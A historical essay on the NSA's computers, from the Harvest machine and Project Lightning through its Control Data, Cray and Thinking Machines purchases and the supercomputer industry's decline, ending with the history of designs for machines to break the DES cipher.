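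After IBM submitted its design, a group of 14 programmers and three engineers chose 15 problems they considered typical of the agency's needs and made what Snyder calls rough estimates of how long Harvest would take on each. For most, they also estimated the time on another computer or a special-purpose machine. They concluded in a report of 31 July 1957 that Harvest would be faster than the equipment then in use, in most cases by a factor of 100 to 200. For jobs that were mostly sorting, they estimated that it would be 50 to 100 times as fast as the IBM 705, a commercial data-processing computer. The commonly quoted range of 50 to 200 probably combines these two results.

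The comparison was therefore with whatever the agency was using in 1957, and the 705 is the only commercial model that Snyder names. The factor of 100 to 200 is also suspicious because IBM had promised exactly that improvement when it first described Stretch in 1955, before it had a design for Harvest. By July 1956, a year before the evaluation, the agency's planners were expecting a hundredfold gain, according to Snyder's later article. The evaluators may well have reached the same range independently from their 15 problems, but they were working from IBM's specifications for parts that did not yet exist.

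Some of those parts turned out slower than IBM had specified.

| | Planned | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a word in the fast memory | 0.5 microseconds | 0.9 microseconds |
| Time to reach a word in the large memory | 2 microseconds | 2.18 microseconds |
| Time per character in the streaming unit | 0.2 microseconds | 0.3 microseconds |
| Tape cartridges available automatically | 240 | 480 |
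| Delivery | October 1960 | January 1962 |
| Cost | original estimate | about 32% higher |

The fast memory came in two banks, and a program that alternated between them could bring the average time per access back to about half a microsecond. The streaming unit had no similar workaround. For a job that depended on it entirely, its slower speed alone would reduce a speedup of 100 to 200 times to one of 67 to 133 times. Ordinary arithmetic was also slower than planned. Sorting probably suffered least, since it relies heavily on tape and the Tractor tape system met all its goals.

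Commercial computers had meanwhile improved. The agency returned one of its IBM 705s in 1960 and retired its first IBM 704 in 1962. Both models used vacuum tubes, and the agency had since acquired an IBM 7090, which used transistors. A 1962 comparison of Harvest with commercial computers should also include Stretch itself, because IBM sold it to several other customers. Harvest had no lead over Los Alamos in ordinary arithmetic.

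Neither of Snyder's histories reports a timed comparison between the finished Harvest and another computer. Harvest was probably still tens of times faster than any machine a company could buy in 1962 at searching, counting and sorting very large files, because no other machine had its streaming unit or its tape library. Snyder's assessment at the end of 1963 was more modest than the famous figure. He thought Harvest was probably the most logically sophisticated computer in existence, and called it "one of the fastest computers in operation".

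### Fourteen years in service

Harvest's sophistication made it hard to program. IBM first proposed to adapt the software it was writing for Los Alamos and combine it with Fortran, its language for scientific calculation. The agency wanted more emphasis on text, and in July 1959 a new group at the agency began to specify Alpha, a language in which programmers could describe operations on text in English words. Alpha had a symbol for a character that the sender had certainly transmitted but the listening post could not make out.

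By February 1960 the agency and IBM could see that much of Alpha would not be ready when the machine arrived, so they agreed on a minimum version. About 35 IBM employees were working on it that summer. The software contract came to $2,189,000 and ran until the end of November 1963, 22 months after the hardware arrived. Together with the three design studies, the programming cost about $4.2 million, more than IBM's original price for an entire Stretch. Snyder gives the percentage by which Harvest went over its estimate, but not what the hardware cost.

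Accounts differ on how well Harvest worked. Sieg's NSA history describes a machine that was very difficult to use and never ran several programs at once, though its planners had intended it to. Snyder writes that its potential "came into its own only gradually", but that it functioned very well throughout and did jobs that were inconceivable on any other computer. Frances Allen, an IBM researcher who helped to develop Alpha, remembered it as very advanced for its time. These accounts can all be true if the agency needed several years to learn how to use the machine, and the software dates suggest that it did.

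IBM's experts helped run Harvest but were not allowed to see its results. i360Gov reports that the NSA draped the printer in black cloth and let only its own people look underneath. The design was much less secret, since IBM's engineers described it in a book in 1962. The NSA declassified a batch of planning and design papers only in 2010, and fpgacpu.ca's *HARVEST* now collects many of them.

Harvest ran until 27 February 1976. According to *Harvest*, a talk by the retired IBM researcher Capek, it was shut down because its mechanical parts had "literally worn out". One custom part of the tape library was beyond repair, and its manufacturer had gone out of business. IBM declined to rebuild the design with newer circuits, and no one else has built a computer on the same plan since, so the agency had no supplier for a successor to its unique machine.

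The NSA replaced Harvest with a Cray-1, a supercomputer that other customers could also buy. According to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's *On the NSA's Supercomputer from the 1960s* (2026), the Cray-1 could outperform Harvest "at nearly any task, including text processing". Harvest had therefore lost its lead in text processing, its specialty, by 1976. A commercial computer may have caught up earlier, because the NSA kept Harvest until it would no longer run.

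### Lightning

While IBM was designing Harvest, the agency was also paying for research into circuits that would make it obsolete. Snyder repeats a story that Project Lightning began at a cocktail party in July 1956. Some of the agency's planners were complaining to Canine that no computer, however powerful, kept up with what the analysts wanted, and he burst out, "Build me a thousand megacycle machine! I'll get the money!" Within days, the project had a budget of $25 million for five years.

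Sieg's version, with the Hoover study and Engstrom's review of the Soviet ciphers behind it, better explains why the government agreed to pay. Snyder's article does not mention Soviet ciphers. Both accounts can be true, since Canine was determined to have the plans under way before he retired. The Deputy Secretary of Defense approved Lightning in October 1956, and President Eisenhower personally backed it. Howard Campaigne, who ran the program for the agency, had contractors at work by June 1957.

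Snyder believed that Lightning was the largest computer research effort the US government had supported. It was still far smaller than the effort the Hoover study called for. Its budget was little more than 1% of the roughly $2 billion spent on the atomic bomb project.

A thousand megacycles is a billion pulses a second, a hundred times the rate of the circuits planned for Stretch. At that rate a new pulse begins every nanosecond, and light travels only 30 centimeters in that time. While a signal crossed ten meters of cable between two cabinets, more than thirty new pulses would begin. Faster switches would therefore be of little use unless the machine also became much smaller.

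The planners soon interpreted Canine's phrase more loosely, to mean a system that could run the agency's tests a thousand times as fast as existing equipment, whatever the pulse rate. Some of the gain could come from better logic, as it had with Swish. If better logic made a machine ten times as fast, for example, the circuits would need to be only a hundred times as fast. But most of the research went into the circuits.

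Eight main contractors took part, each following a different line of research. Snyder names IBM, RCA and Remington Rand's Univac division, which by then belonged to Sperry Rand. IBM worked on superconductors, metals that lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. In a switch called the cryotron, current in one wire created a magnetic field that destroyed the superconductivity of another, and so turned it off. The cryotron worked only in extreme cold, but Sieg mistakenly writes that its purpose was to lower the temperature at which computers ran. Other researchers tried tunnel diodes, which are very fast semiconductor switches, and memories made of thin magnetic film instead of cores.

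Sperry Rand's work had the clearest practical results. Its Norwalk plant developed a faster diode that Harvest needed to select addresses in its high-speed memory, so at least in this case the supposed rivals helped each other. The company also built what may have been the first thin-film memory that a computer could search by content instead of by address. It used thin film for the fast memory of the Univac 1107, a commercial computer first delivered in 1962. Snyder adds that the agency used other parts and techniques from Lightning in its special-purpose machines, but does not say which.

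Lightning also led to 320 patent applications, 71 university theses and more than 160 articles in technical journals. The contractors sent progress reports to the Atomic Energy Commission and to Air Force and Navy laboratories, and presented their work at three government symposia. The agency kept the purpose secret but let researchers share much of the science. It probably had to do this to get good researchers at companies and universities to take part. Sharing the science meant that any advance in circuits would soon be available to others.

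In 1964, soon after the program ended, Snyder wrote that Lightning had undoubtedly been the greatest influence on the new generation of computers with operating times measured in nanoseconds. By 1977 he was more cautious. He still believed it had pushed companies to speed up their own research, but most of the commercial computers that followed relied mainly on transistors and on integrated circuits, which put many components on one piece of semiconductor. The agency had stopped paying for IBM's superconducting research in 1961, though it later helped fund a revival. The exotic devices were fast in the laboratory, but semiconductors were easier to mass-produce.

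## Control Data and Cray supercomputers at the NSA, 1963–1996

While the NSA's programmers were still learning to use Harvest, the agency was changing how it acquired computers. From the mid-1960s, according to Sieg's NSA history, it bought commercial machines as well as building its own, and its programmers wrote special software to adapt them to its work. For general-purpose computing, it now chose from much the same commercial models as oil companies and weather services.

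The trouble with Nomad and Harvest had supported this approach. Hogan (1986), in *General and Special-Purpose Computers*, a report for a supercomputing institute that worked for the agency, warned against pushing technology to its limits to build only one or a few machines. Such a project usually runs so late that the finished computer is no longer worth its price, because the delay adds to the cost and other manufacturers improve their products in the meantime. Hogan also valued general-purpose computers because they could run a new program as soon as someone had written it.

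The agency also had far more routine data to process. Raw intercepts used to travel to Washington by courier and took weeks to arrive, according to Thomas Johnson's official history for the NSA. In 1961 Juanita Moody, an NSA manager, told a group of analysts that they were "producing history" and not intelligence. The agency then gave its Morse operators a modified teletype machine that punched a computer-readable tape as they typed. Later it put small Honeywell computers, at $12,500 each, in the listening posts. Each could take in the work of 128 operators and sent the results to headquarters about every six hours. Ordinary commercial computers could sort these files, but the agency needed many of them.

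The figure of more than 100 computers on almost five acres by 1968 comes from General Marshall Carter, the agency's director at the time, who liked to boast about it. Johnson writes that in 1963 the collection was already by far the largest in the country, and probably in the world. The agency's computers were then worth more than those of the Census Bureau, the headquarters of the Social Security Administration and all the field offices of the Internal Revenue Service combined. Johnson does not compare them with those of any private company or foreign government, so the claim about the world looks like a reasonable guess rather than a count.

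Much of this equipment did not break codes. *NSA Used UNIVAC Computers* (Gray, 2015) collects passages from Johnson's volumes that describe the machines of the 1970s. Five IBM mainframes processed intercepted traffic in batches, mostly at night. Staff carried tapes to them by hand because they were so hard to connect to other makers' computers. Two Univacs searched unencrypted commercial messages for words on a list. Two other Univacs passed short reports to the analysts who watched the Soviet Union around the clock. When the Soviet navy held a huge exercise in 1975, the load on these two more than doubled, to 88,000 jobs a day, and two years later the system crashed seven times in one day. Codebreaking still used the most computing and had four large complexes of its own.

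### Control Data

The main computers in those complexes came from a company with roots in the Navy's codebreaking office. In 1957 William Norris, a wartime Navy codebreaker who had helped to found ERA, left the company that had bought it and started Control Data Corporation. Seymour Cray went with him. One of Control Data's first products, the 1604, went to the Navy in 1960. *Cryptology's Role in the Early Development of Computer Capabilities* (Boone and Hearn, 2015) traces this line of people from the war to the 1980s. It also stresses the role of Louis Tordella, another Navy codebreaker, who was the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974 and argued throughout for buying the most advanced computers.

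Cray's next design, the CDC 6600, replaced Stretch as the world's fastest computer. *Thirty four people including the janitor* (michalbrennek, 2026) dates the start of work to about spring 1961 and the announcement to 22 August 1963. The title comes from a memo that Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM, wrote six days after the announcement, asking how such a small team had overtaken his company.

Control Data shipped the first 6600 to Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, in September 1964. The NSA, which Boone and Hearn call an early customer, acquired two 6600s and a 6400, a related model. Thelen's *Control Data Corporation, CDC-6600 & 7600* says the 6400 used the same hardware technology and could run the same programs. Control Data sold more than 100 of the 6600, so the agency had fewer than one in fifty.

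The agency then bought its successor, the 7600, which Sieg's NSA history mistakenly calls the 7700. By 1978 the main codebreaking complex was called Hypercan, for "high performance cryptanalysis", and all its parts still relied on Control Data processors. These were excellent machines, but universities and weather centers had them too.

### Counting bits

The best-known story about the NSA's influence on these computers concerns the population count, an instruction on the 6600 that counted how many of the 60 bits in a word were ones. Physicists and engineers had little obvious use for it, but it is very helpful for counting matching letters.

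To use it, a program can store each of two messages as five strings of bits, with the first bit of every letter in one string, the second bit of every letter in the next, and so on. The program compares each string with the corresponding string of the other message, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. It then merges the five results, keeping a 1 wherever any of them has a 1. The merged string has a 0 for each pair of letters that match and a 1 for each pair that do not. For XQRTAB and QRTXAB, the streams that illustrated Abner's Swish instruction, the merged string is 111100. The count of 1s is 4, so two of the six letters match.

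On the 6600 this took five comparisons, four merges and one count for 60 letters at a time. Adding up the ones without the count instruction would have taken many more steps. The agency has not published its own programs, but anyone who ran this test constantly would have wanted the instruction.

None of the released histories shows that the NSA asked for it. The closest thing to documentation is in Hogan's report. In April 1961, researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit whose mathematicians worked for the agency, described a new instruction for the CDC 1604. It would use a spare operation code to perform logic and counting on the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the data it is working on. Cray's team was starting on the 6600 at almost the same time. The idea could easily have reached Cray from IDA or the agency, but the dates alone don't prove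 that it did.

The population count instruction was an older idea. *Pop Count Instruction and crytanalysis* (Couperus, 1999), a mailing-list message from a Control Data employee, quotes a report that the Manchester Mark I, an early British computer, had the same instruction. Alan Turing, who had broken German ciphers during the war, had specified it.

Couperus also repeats a legend that one of the first of each new Control Data model went to a "good customer", whose anonymous truck collected it from the factory, and that nobody at the company heard of it again. Leichter (2021), in *Population Count (POPC) instruction*, tells a more elaborate version in which the driver takes a 6600 to a place in the desert and finds a car waiting there. Neither writer claims to have seen the truck. Leichter also doubts that the population count instruction matters much to codebreaking.

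Couperus's account of a later episode is better evidence, because it describes the company's own work. In the 1980s Control Data left the instruction out of its 180 series. One of the first of these computers went to a secretive customer, which complained so loudly that the company's programmers had to write a fast substitute. At least one such customer therefore depended on the instruction, whoever had first asked for it. Control Data had also improved the instruction over the years, moving it from the division circuit in the 6600 to a separate circuit in the 7600.

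### The first Cray-1

Cray left Control Data in 1972 and founded Cray Research. The company's first computer, the Cray-1, was a vector machine, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers. It held these rows in eight registers of 64 numbers each. To add two rows, it fed the pairs through its adding circuit one after another, and once the circuit was full, a result came out every 12.5 nanoseconds. Each sum could go straight to the multiplying circuit before the whole row was finished, so both circuits could work at once. This gave the Cray-1 a top speed of 160 million operations a second.

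The same design worked for logic on strings of bits. One instruction could compare 64 words of 64 bits each, or 4,096 bits. The Cray-1, a commercial computer, could have matched a thousand 140-letter messages against one another in about a minute, using the method of five bit strings at 80 million logical operations a second and allowing for the steps that slide one message past the other. The agency's special designs for this task were slower, at 49 minutes for Harvest and just under six for Sled.

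Agency sources disagree about when the NSA got its first Cray computer. Sieg's NSA history states that the agency bought the first of Cray's computers in 1976. Boone and Hearn write that Los Alamos and the NSA both took delivery that year. Other agency material gives 1978.

The claim to the first Cray-1 is wrong. Serial number 1 went to Los Alamos in 1976 for a six-month trial, according to *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3*, a page by the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) about its own Cray-1. NCAR calls itself the first official customer. It received serial number 3 in July 1977 and accepted it that December, and Cray Research began to earn revenue only then.

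This makes even a later delivery to the NSA in 1976 unlikely. The machine would have had to be serial number 2, and the agency would have had to use it for a year or more without paying. Cray Research had sold shares to the public, so it could not simply have left a multimillion-dollar sale out of its accounts. Johnson describes codebreaking complexes in which Control Data still supplied every main processor in 1978, which also fits a first Cray delivery around then. By 1979 Cray Research was listing unnamed "agencies" of the Defense Department among the recipients of its first deliveries. The NSA therefore probably received its first Cray-1 in 1978, or a little earlier. The 1976 date may come from an order placed that year, or from the shutdown of Harvest that February.

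Hogan's report might have settled the question, but censors blacked out its entire section on the introduction of supercomputers, which it lists among the agency's successes.

### Folklore

Early buyers of the Cray-1 got very little software with it. Cray Research was still writing the operating system when NCAR's machine arrived. The company's programmers spent the second half of 1977 finishing their work at NCAR and released the first standard software package in 1978.

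The NSA ran its own operating system, called Folklore. Little about its design is public, but the reasons for having it are clear. The agency already had experienced programmers, it needed software suited to analysts testing one idea after another, and it could not let a manufacturer's staff watch its jobs run. Government energy laboratories also wrote and shared their own system, which by 1984 ran on 30 to 40% of the Cray computers in the United States.

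Adapting a commercial machine with software was much cheaper than having IBM design a custom machine like Harvest. NCAR paid $8.86 million for its Cray-1, including disks, and an agency that bought one could use it alongside others of the same model and replace it when something better came out. But each new generation of Cray computers could run most of the programs the agency had written for the last one. This gave the agency a good reason to keep buying Crays, and switching to other machines became harder as its programs accumulated.

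### From the X-MP to the Y-MP

In 1983 the NSA received a Cray X-MP. The agency's *Computer Development* (2021), the text of a museum exhibit, calls it "the first supercomputer Cray ever delivered to a customer site". Cray Research had already been delivering supercomputers for years, so this must refer to the first X-MP. The exhibit also describes the machine as arguably the world's most powerful computer when it arrived.

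An older NSA museum text gives the Cray X-MP's speed as 420 million operations a second and wrongly attributes this to "serial processing". The X-MP had two vector processors and a clock that ticked about 105 million times a second. If each processor completes an addition and a multiplication on every tick, the total is 420 million operations a second. The NSA soon doubled the machine's memory from two million words to four million.

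The X-MP is the clearest case of early delivery to the NSA in these years, but the lead was short. The first X-MP order that Cray Research announced came from Digital Productions, which made computer graphics for films, and the European weather center also ordered one. Both expected delivery in the last quarter of 1983, so the NSA's lead over them would have been less than a year. In 1986 Apple ordered an X-MP with four processors, twice as many as the NSA's machine had.

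The agency also bought a Cray-2, which had a very large memory and could count bits for a whole row of words with one instruction. Cray Research delivered the first two Cray-2s in 1985. In 1993 a Y-MP replaced the X-MP. According to Sieg's NSA history, it performed 2.67 billion operations a second and had 32 gigabytes of memory, about 2,000 times as much as a good personal computer had. It ran so hot that a liquid coolant had to flow through its circuit boards. The NSA had no lead with this model, since NASA's Ames Research Center had received the first Y-MP in 1988.

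These dates help settle the disagreement between Sieg, who thought the agency was almost always well ahead, and the retired officer who remembered it losing ground from the 1970s. The foreword to Burke's book treats the officer's version as conventional wisdom and agrees with it. The purchases support the officer on general-purpose computers. After Harvest, the agency's advantage was in how many of them it owned. It was at best a few months ahead with any model, and usually somebody else had it first.

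### A shrinking market

The NSA depended on companies continuing to build the commercial supercomputers it bought. In 1977 its scientific advisers set up a study of special-purpose devices, and their report also urged the agency to prepare for a slowdown in commercial supercomputer development. Hogan wrote in 1986 that the slowdown had still not happened, but it came within the next ten years.

The fullest account is a Top Secret article, *NSA and the Supercomputer Industry*, which appeared in the NSA's internal journal in 1995. Censors removed the author's name but left the job title, an assistant technical director in the Office of Cryptanalytic Processing. The article presents the author's opinions, not agency policy, and is unusually frank because the author was writing for colleagues and had no need to impress the public.

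The agency had by then built what the author calls the largest single-site, single-mission supercomputer complex in the world. An organization with several sites or many kinds of users could have owned more. The agency used most of the complex for codebreaking: mathematical research, the diagnosis of unknown cipher systems, the development of attacks, and daily decryption. The complex also held software that had cost close to $3 billion to develop, nearly all of it for Cray Research's vector machines. That was more than three times the company's annual sales, which were then about $950 million.

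Meanwhile, sales of systems that cost over $10 million, the kind the agency wanted most, were falling by almost half every year. Worldwide revenue from all high-performance computers fell from $2.9 billion in 1992 to $2.3 billion in 1993. Sixteen American makers, including Control Data, had failed or left the business, and two more were in bankruptcy proceedings. Intel's supercomputer division depended on money from the company's chip business, and Tera had never sold a machine. Only four American companies made a profit and had capable computers, usable software and a significant share of the market. Of these, only Cray Research could meet the agency's hardest demands.

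The government was spending less on supercomputers, export controls made them hard to sell abroad, and Japanese companies with many other products were investing heavily in research. But supercomputer makers suffered most from the microprocessor, a complete processor on a single chip, which companies made by the million for desktop computers.

Designing a fast processor costs about the same however many copies the maker sells. If a design costs $200 million and the company sells 50 supercomputers, each buyer must pay $4 million toward it. If the company sells two million desktop computers instead, each buyer pays $100. High sales also pay for the next design and for new chip factories, whose cost was rising so fast that, in the author's view, only mass-market processors could fund them. A vector processor might remain faster than any single microprocessor, but a few dozen buyers had to cover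 its costs, while the cheap microprocessors improved every year.

The same pressure affected memory. Chipmakers knew how to build the large, very fast memory chips the agency needed, but they mostly made a slower type that sold better for desktop computers. The author suggested that the government might have to intervene when something it needed had no commercial market.

### Frostburg and the parallel machines

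Massively parallel machines, a new kind of supercomputer, connected hundreds or thousands of ordinary processors. The NSA was an early buyer. In the early 1990s it paid the Thinking Machines Corporation $25 million for a CM-5, whose microprocessors came from the same family as those in Sun's desktop workstations. The agency named the machine Frostburg and used it for advanced mathematics. Sieg's NSA history gives its speed as 65 billion operations a second, about 24 times that of the Y-MP.

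That is a theoretical maximum, and the 1995 article explains why the agency often could not get near it. In a vector machine, every processor can reach any word in one large memory at about the same speed. In a parallel machine of that time, each processor had its own small memory. If a program needed an entry from a table too big for one of these memories, the processor usually had to request it from another processor over a network and wait for the reply. These delays were a serious handicap for codebreaking programs that look up entries in huge tables in no predictable order. According to the article, many manufacturers had never learned that fast processors are of little use if they are "starved for data".

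Some problems avoid this difficulty. In a key search, which tries every possible key of a cipher, each processor can take its own share of the keys and work alone until one finds the right key. The author writes that such problems were only a small fraction of what the NSA's supercomputers did.

Parallel machines were also hard to program. The agency had used its parallel machines very well, but only by assigning its best programmers to them, and it had few people that good. Researchers diagnosing an unknown cipher who wanted to test ideas quickly still preferred the vector machines. None of the $3 billion of old software would run on a parallel machine without expensive rewriting.

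Frostburg was less secret than most of the agency's computers. The first public TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest computers, in June 1993, listed a CM-5 at the NSA in third place. Los Alamos was first, with a CM-5 about twice the size. Thinking Machines was one of the two companies bankrupt by 1995.

### The Cray-3 contract

In 1989 Seymour Cray left Cray Research and set up Cray Computer Corporation to build the Cray-3. Its circuits used gallium arsenide, a semiconductor faster than silicon but much harder to manufacture. By 1994 the company was short of money and had not sold any Cray-3s.

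In August of that year the NSA agreed to a joint development contract worth up to $9.2 million. Farber (1994), in *Cray Computer & NSA To Develop Scalable Supercomputer*, forwarded the news to a mailing list and wryly compared the deal to the government's rescue of the carmaker Chrysler. The contract was for an unusual hybrid of a Cray-3 with two vector processors and an array of 512,000 very simple processors, all carrying out the same instruction at the same time on different data. The array had 128 million bytes of memory, or about 250 for each processor, which is far too little for ordinary programs but enough to hold a short piece of cipher text and a key to try on it.

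This was closer to the old practice of commissioning a machine than the agency's purchases from Cray Research had been. The NSA was offering only about what NCAR had paid for one Cray-1 seventeen years earlier, without adjusting for inflation, though Cray Computer had to support the whole development of an exotic technology. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 1995, and by the time the agency's article appeared, it was one of the sixteen on the list of defunct companies.

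### The forecasts of 1995

According to the NSA article, the agency "alone cannot sustain the health" of Cray Research, its main supplier, or any other manufacturer. To keep Cray at its current size without other customers, the agency would have had to spend about $950 million a year with the company. The article called for the government to treat the industry as critical to national defense. It suggested that several defense agencies could set aside a fixed sum for purchases each year, and that the government could relax export controls and fund research and trial purchases from small companies. These measures would have spread the cost of supporting the NSA's supplier across customers that did not break codes.

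The author expected Cray Research to remain unbeatable until 1998 and advised the agency to rely on it for most of its codebreaking until then. The author thought it "highly unlikely" that the company would go out of business within five years. If it did, the agency would have plenty of warning, could keep its existing machines running, and would start moving its software to other computers.

Silicon Graphics, a maker of graphics workstations and one of the four healthy companies, bought Cray Research in early 1996. The Cray name and products survived, so the NSA did not suddenly lose its supplier, but Cray's new owner earned most of its money from other products. In 2000 Silicon Graphics sold the Cray business to Tera, which as of 1995 had never sold a machine, and Tera renamed itself Cray.

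The author also underestimated Intel. At the end of 1996, a computer Intel had built for a weapons laboratory from thousands of processors of a type sold for desktop machines became the first to pass a trillion operations a second. The record showed how fast a machine made from cheap processors could already be. It did not prove that the machine could do the agency's work well, since the author's objections had been about memory and software, not raw speed.

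The longer-term forecasts were better. The author predicted a shakeout between 1998 and 2000 and thought the industry might have no room for two companies the size of Cray Research. The author also thought that after 2000 parallel machines might themselves give way to clusters, groups of more or less ordinary computers joined by a network. By the mid-2000s most TOP500 computers were clusters. The author had expected this to happen only if business customers demanded faster networks and larger memories, because no one else bought enough to make manufacturers change their products.

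According to the article, Silicon Graphics had an advantage over Cray Research because its customers in multimedia and entertainment gave it a volume market. Demand for computer graphics, especially from gamers, later paid for the development of the chips companies now use to train AI. The NSA had helped create the supercomputer industry, but it had no comparable influence over a market of that size.

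## Machines built to break one kind of cipher

Special-purpose devices could give the NSA a much larger lead than the supercomputers it bought. The agency has released almost nothing about the devices it built after 1960, so the best evidence of what such hardware can do comes from a civilian cipher. Because that cipher's design was public, outsiders could calculate what it would take to break it.

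### Circuits instead of instructions

That cipher is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government issued on 23 November 1977 to protect unclassified data, according to NIST's short history, *Data Encryption Standard*. IBM designed the cipher and the NSA modified it. DES encrypts text in 64-bit blocks, using 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the block with 48 bits taken from the key, passes the result through eight small substitution tables, and shuffles the resulting bits.

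A general-purpose computer has to do this one instruction at a time, and it needs several instructions to move one bit to a new place in a word. On a chip made for DES, the shuffle is only a pattern of wires, and all eight tables work at once. Meissner (1976), in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*, reports that two large computers of the day, the IBM 370/155 and the Univac 1108, took about 7 milliseconds to encrypt a block, not counting key preparation. A test circuit that the Bureau of Standards had built from 181 chips took 8 microseconds, making it nearly 900 times as fast.

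Fixed circuits also make it easier to do many things at once. The first chapter of *Cracking DES*, hosted on the computer security site Packet Storm, explains that the designers of an ordinary processor must allow for every combination of instructions because they do not know which ones it will run. A designer who knows the job in advance can fill a chip with copies of one small circuit and put dozens of these chips on a board. Even with a slow clock, such a chip can outperform the fastest general-purpose computer at that job.

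This speed has drawbacks. Durrell Hillis of the chipmaker Motorola told the Bureau's workshop that even a slight change to an existing chip meant starting over. A factory had to make about a million chips before its output of good ones became steady, so small orders were expensive. Large commercial production runs were already shutting out small buyers, including the military. Another comment was that users could quickly make the whole machine obsolete by changing their encryption procedure. The Navy had learned this in 1948, when the Soviet cipher machine Longfellow went off the air.

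### The agency's devices after 1960

According to a 1995 NSA article on the supercomputer industry, analysts used supercomputers to develop new attacks on ciphers, some of which later moved to special-purpose devices or fast desktop computers. The agency therefore built fixed circuits only after working out on a flexible machine what they should do.

It also needed the supercomputer companies' help to build them. According to the article, many of its current and future devices would not have been possible "without an extremely close relationship" with these companies. Censors removed the text that followed, so the public does not know what the companies contributed. They probably supplied their specialty, fast circuits and ways of packing and cooling them. If so, the decline of the supercomputer industry threatened the agency's secret machines as well as the ones it bought openly.

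Sieg's NSA history describes one custom system of the 1980s in some detail. The system, Rissman, processed telemetry, the measurements that missiles and spacecraft radio to the ground, rather than breaking ciphers. It combined custom hardware with three Intel 8086 processors, also sold for small computers, and commercial VAX-11 minicomputers. It was in daily use until the end of the Cold War, often around the clock. If the codebreaking devices followed the same pattern, engineers designed special circuits only for the work that ordinary processors did badly.

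By the early 1990s the agency also had a small chip plant at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. The released histories hardly mention it. Sieg writes that the agency had "a great demand for microchips", and the rest of that paragraph is blacked out. The 1995 article warns that if Cray Research failed, the agency would depend even more on its chip manufacturing technologies, but censors also cut part of that sentence. The plant let the agency make batches of a few thousand chips, too small to interest a company, without showing the circuits to outsiders. But the cost of new chip factories was rising so fast that a small government plant would soon have fallen behind the commercial ones. The agency has not disclosed how many of the chips went into codebreaking devices and how many into equipment for protecting American messages.

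### A machine with a million chips

Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, describes the suspicion behind the first design for a DES-breaking machine. In 1974 Diffie, a cryptographer at Stanford, heard that an IBM cipher was about to become a national standard. Diffie reasoned that the NSA would not want a strong standard, because it could not read the messages, but would be badly embarrassed if it endorsed a weak one and someone found out. When the government published the proposed cipher in March 1975, Diffie thought the agency had solved this problem with a cipher that might itself be sound but whose key was just short enough to find by trying every possibility.

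A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2⁵⁶ keys, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. To search them, an attacker needs one block of original text and its encrypted form. The machine encrypts the original under one key after another until the result matches. A wrong key produces an effectively random 64-bit block, one of 2⁶⁴ possibilities, so the chance of a false match anywhere in the search is only about 1 in 256. Testing the matching key on a second block shows whether it is the right one.

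A chip that tried a million keys a second would need almost 2,300 years to try them all. Diffie and Martin Hellman, also at Stanford, proposed a machine with a million such chips. Together, the chips would try 10¹² keys a second and finish in about 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours. On average, they would find the right key halfway through, after 10 hours.

The design was large but simple. Each chip would search its own share of the keys and report only to the unit above it, so the wiring would not get more complicated as the machine grew. Some chips would fail every day, but a failed chip would spoil the search only if the right key was in its share. Diffie and Hellman expected the million chips to fill 100 cabinets and draw 400 kilowatts. They put the cost at $20 million, or about $5,000 per key found, which implies about 4,000 keys over four and a half years of continuous running. They expected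 the cost per key to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years.

Johnson's official history for the NSA supports part of Diffie's suspicion. It records that the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two compromised on 56. At 48 bits, Diffie and Hellman's machine could have tried every key in less than five minutes.

### The government's reply

The Bureau of Standards invited 20 experts from industry, universities and government, including Diffie, to a two-day workshop in August 1976 to estimate what a key-search machine would require. Meissner lists the designs they considered.

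| Design | Ready | Cost | Time to try every key | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Cray-1 or similar supercomputer with added circuits | 1978 | $9–11 million | 23–91 years | not given |
| A future supercomputer with added circuits | 1982 | $10–12 million | 5–12 years | 60–70% |
| 1,000 boards of standard chips | 1979 | $4 million | 9 years | 70% |
| 200 units of very fast standard circuits | 1982 | $13.5 million | 3 months | 60% |
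| Superconducting switches | 1990 | $50 million | 1 day | 10% |
| A million custom chips | 1990 | $72 million | 1 day | 10–20% |

The report was the government's answer to Diffie and Hellman. Its summary mentions only the one-day machine and concludes that nobody could have one in operation before 1990. The workshop's price was higher than theirs mostly because it allowed $50 for each chip instead of $10. The workshop also expected the machine to use 12 megawatts, three-quarters of that for cooling.

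Some of these doubts were reasonable. One participant objected that a chip of the time would need 40 microseconds to test a key, rather than one microsecond. The experts thought a fast enough chip would require silicon on sapphire, an unusual process that would take years to become available in quantity. But even at 40 microseconds per key, a million chips would have tried every key in 33 days.

The table also gives reason to doubt the summary. The experts estimated a 60% chance that a machine costing $13.5 million could be ready by 1982 and find a key in six weeks on average. Its units worked independently, so a richer buyer could have ordered more of them. At the same price per unit, about $100 million would have bought eight times as many and cut the average to about five days. The NSA could therefore have had a slow DES machine in the early 1980s for less than the price of two Cray-1s,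 but it is much less certain that it could have had a fast one in 1977.

The participants also discussed whether anyone could build such a machine in secret. An order for a million chips would not have attracted much attention for its size alone, since Rockwell was making two to three million calculator chips a month. But Hillis thought that RCA was the only company that might supply so many silicon-on-sapphire chips, and that a supplier would look closely at any unfamiliar customer who ordered that many. Diffie was less worried about a secret builder than about the NSA, which already had channels for ordering the parts.

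### The machine of 1998

Over the next twenty years, cryptographers continued to design DES machines on paper, at falling estimated prices. In 1993 Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research, a telephone equipment laboratory, designed one down to the boards and cabinets. It would use 57,600 chips, cost about a million dollars and find a key in three and a half hours on average. Diffie recalls Wiener saying that a director at the laboratory could have hidden the cost in an ordinary budget.

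The US government was meanwhile pressing companies not to sell anything stronger than DES. Officials said governments could not decrypt DES messages, or that it would take a multimillion-dollar network of computers months to decrypt one. In 1997 the company RSA offered a prize for breaking a DES message. Volunteers using computers across the Internet broke it in five months, and another group won a second contest in 39 days early in 1998.

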